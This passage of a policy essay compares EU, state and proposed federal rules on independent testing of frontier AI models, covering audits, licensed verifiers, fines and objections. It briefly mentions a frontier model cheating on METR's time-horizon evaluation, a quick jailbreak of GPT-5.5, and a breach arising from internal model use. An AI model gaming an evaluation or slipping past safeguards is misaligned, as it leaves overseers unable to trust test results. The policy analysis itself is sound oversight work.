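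| EU Code of Practice | A summary, where needed | No | Yes, with two exceptions | Companies that signed; August 2025 | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No | Developers with revenue above $500 million; January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | No | No, but it creates a list of approved verifiers | No | Verifiers that apply; rules due by January 2028 | Loss of approval |
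| California AB 1405 | No | No, but it regulates the auditors | No | AI auditors; January 2029 | Removal from the register |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Every year | For the auditor | Developers with revenue above $500 million; January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | No | Developers with revenue above $500 million; January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
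| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Yes | Every year | For auditors and licensed verifiers | Three size tiers; about a year after it becomes law | $1 million per violation per day |
| White House Accord | No | A promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | No set terms | Six companies; September 2026 | None |

The EU comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets them use their own staff. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice as one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models. A company is exempt if it can show that its model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting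 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models makes sense for small updates. But the developer is the first to judge whether a model is similar, and weak tests can make a more dangerous model look the same as the last one. The exception for companies that can't find an outside tester is also understandable, but a company could qualify for it by offering terms that testers are unlikely to accept.

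OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it can do so without making the Code's commitment to use outside evaluators.

In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird (2026). New York's RAISE Act follows a year later and similarly requires developers to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that under both laws, developers only have to describe how they use outside evaluators, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting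 that it used none. New York's requirements may become more detailed, because the law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois became the first state to require an independent audit when its governor signed a law in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer writes its own safety framework, and the auditor checks only whether the developer followed it and met the law's publication rules. The law doesn't require anyone to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

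The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the law's definitions don't include "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture, which helps other companies adopt Claude, could audit Anthropic. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days and send state officials a copy, which can have the same redactions as the public version.

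The fines in Illinois are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the technology distributor Carahsoft, and only the attorney general can impose them. The developer in the earlier invented example gained $50 million by skipping promised tests, so a $3 million fine would not deter it even if the state caught every violation, unless a court counted many violations at once. The FRONTIER Act counts each day separately, so a violation lasting a year could cost $365 million. That would deter the same developer if it thought the chance of punishment was above about 14%.

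California's two laws of 9 September 2026 regulate the people who check AI companies, and the legislature weakened both. The final version of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) forbids auditors to negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier versions would also have barred them from joining the company within a year of the audit, or from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous year. The remaining rule is still useful because it would prohibit the kind of job talks that one METR evaluator had with Anthropic. But it applies only to "covered" audits, which SB 813 defines as audits needed to comply with state law, and METR's voluntary review of Anthropic probably wouldn't count.

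The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as introduced in October. If it passed, it would stop states from making their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill targets. One national rule would be simpler for developers, but if the federal office were slow or lenient, the country could end up with less oversight than Illinois had planned.

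### How licensed verifiers would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed plan for licensing independent verification organisations:

1. An organisation applies to the Commerce Department for a licence. It submits its proposed methods and shows that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. Each very large developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. "Very large" means revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the past three years.
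3. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer later publishes a redacted copy.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then gives its opinion on whether the plan is good enough.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company.

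This goes well beyond the Illinois audit, because the verifier has to judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate. The government also receives the report before the developer can ask for changes. But the bill does not require the verifier's approval before release.

The bill's standard is also more lenient than it may sound. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would meet the standard. Many people would object to taking that risk, especially if most of the benefits went to the company's customers and most of the harm fell on others.

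### Do verifiers serve the public or the developers?

Andrew Freedman of Fathom and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, think licensed verifiers would serve the public. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), they point out that people know about the 2026 hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. They expect the law to create a profession of checkers outside the labs. Fathom argues that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods, and that the government can revoke the licence of one whose work fails. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also backs the FRONTIER Act, partly because it doesn't write into law technical standards that would soon be out of date (King).

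AI Frontiers' objection that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers still applies to the FRONTIER Act. The bill reduces the danger by letting the Commerce Department revoke the licence of a verifier that approved a model whose precautions turn out to be inadequate. A verifier can keep its licence if it reported the problem and the developer failed to act, which gives it a good reason to document any problems it finds.

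However, the bill also gives verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only over death or serious physical injury, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct. If a model caused billions of dollars in damage without injuring anyone, they could not sue the verifier, even if it had lied. Some protection is reasonable, since a small non-profit would be unlikely to accept work that could bankrupt it. But a verifier that lied in its reports should not have this protection. The bill could also have the Commerce Department assign verifiers to developers, with few other changes.

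The benefit developers get from hiring a verifier also affects whom the verifier serves. Under an early version of SB 813, if someone sued a certified developer over harm from its model, the developer would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Developers would have had a reason to hire lenient verifiers, since they could get this protection from them most easily. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. It doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier, and it lets verifiers charge the companies they assess. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported SB 813 and AB 1405 as a pair. The two bills may well produce better auditors, but neither gives developers much reason to use them.

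Kalkar and colleagues worry instead that a system built around frontier companies and catastrophic risks will answer developers' questions while neglecting those of hospitals, employers and people affected by AI decisions. This criticism is fair if verifiers are supposed to make AI safe in general, but it is weaker as an objection to testing frontier models, because a hospital that checks its own AI tool can't find out whether the underlying model would help someone build a weapon.

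### The argument for compulsory testing

Supporters of compulsory outside testing can argue as follows:

1. A frontier model could cause severe harm that nobody can undo after its release.
2. Developers gain from releasing their models, so their own tests are not enough.
3. Outside testers find some dangers that developers miss or play down.
4. Developers don't reliably give outsiders enough time and access unless someone makes them.
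5. The benefits of compulsory testing are greater than the costs.

Good evidence supports most of these premises. UK AISI's quick jailbreak of GPT-5.5 supports the third, and the one-week testing windows of 2025 support the fourth. The first is harder to prove because no model has yet caused a catastrophe.

If the fifth premise is also true, the argument supports a law requiring developers to let outside testers examine their models before release. Making release depend on passing the tests requires one more premise, that the tests are good enough to decide whether a model should be released. Most of the serious disagreement is about that premise.

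Some people have supported a stronger rule, under which models would have to pass a review before release. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that AI needed a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. At the same hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a licensing agency and specific tests that a model would have to pass before deployment. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to The Washington Post. The closest recent proposal in Congress is a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would make developers submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them.

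Anthropic has taken a middle position. It endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and later circulated a draft federal bill. As Kalkar and colleagues describe the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would give outside tests some legal force while leaving most release decisions to developers.

### Objections and replies

Critics say the tests are too immature. A limit of, say, a 40-hour time horizon would have been meaningless for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR's estimate was above or below it depending on how METR counted cheating. Errors would be common even with better tests. Suppose that ten of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches seven of those but also fails 18 of the 90 safe ones. The law would then block 25 models, and 18 of them would be safe. This is a strong objection to automatically banning models that fail, but a much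 weaker one to compulsory testing, because a failed test could lead to closer examination instead. It seems reasonable to require the tests now and let a government block a release only when the evidence is clear, which is roughly how the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work.

Another objection is that there are too few qualified evaluators, as Kalkar and colleagues warn. Freedman and Hadfield think the talent exists but that nothing requires or rewards its use. Both can be true, since a legal requirement would attract more people by creating demand. The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage by starting the duty to hire a verifier a year after the government licenses one with room for clients. There are also few companies to evaluate. If six developers counted as very large, they would need at least 12 reports a year, though each report might require specialists in several fields.

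Developers worry that outsiders would leak their secrets. In Illinois, lawmakers clarified what qualifications auditors need and how proprietary information is protected after Anthropic and others raised concerns, according to The X Radio. Developers there can require auditors to work on site and can restrict copying and note-taking. These protections are mostly sensible, but an auditor who can't keep notes will find it harder to defend an unwelcome finding. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a neutral authority settle disputes over access, and that evaluators be allowed to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Developers could then no longer improve their results by withholding information.

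Compulsory testing could also make it harder for small firms to compete, because a large company can spread the cost over far more revenue. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say they avoided this by tying its duties to large AI budgets (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The annual audit applies only to developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. These limits answer the objection, but a start-up could spend billions on a powerful model and escape the audit because it had not sold anything yet. The government could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, although better training methods may let smaller companies build dangerous models with less money and computing power.

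Some critics think that passing a required test would give false assurance. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, writing that the bill's focus on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill would have required annual outside audits of the largest developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it, while Anthropic had concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Customers may indeed read "passed" as "safe", but developers already advertise their own tests, so the public gets some false assurance without a law. A legal certificate could at least state which version of the model the evaluators tested, what they looked for and when the result expires. SB 813 takes a small step in this direction by requiring the state to announce that its criteria are not an endorsement of any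 AI system.

The hardest objection to answer is that the danger may arise before release, as it did in the Hugging Face breach. Illinois requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use to the state, by default every three months. These summaries could reveal a pattern of problems, but they would probably come too late to stop an attack that lasts a few days.

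A law could instead require outside testing before a developer's staff start using a model widely. This would cover the most dangerous period better, but it would require testing more models and could slow research that never leads to a product. OpenAI has already taken on some of this burden by introducing its own alignment test for GPT-6 Astra before any internal use. A modest first step would be to require developers to run such a test on their most capable models and show an outside evaluator the results before staff get access.
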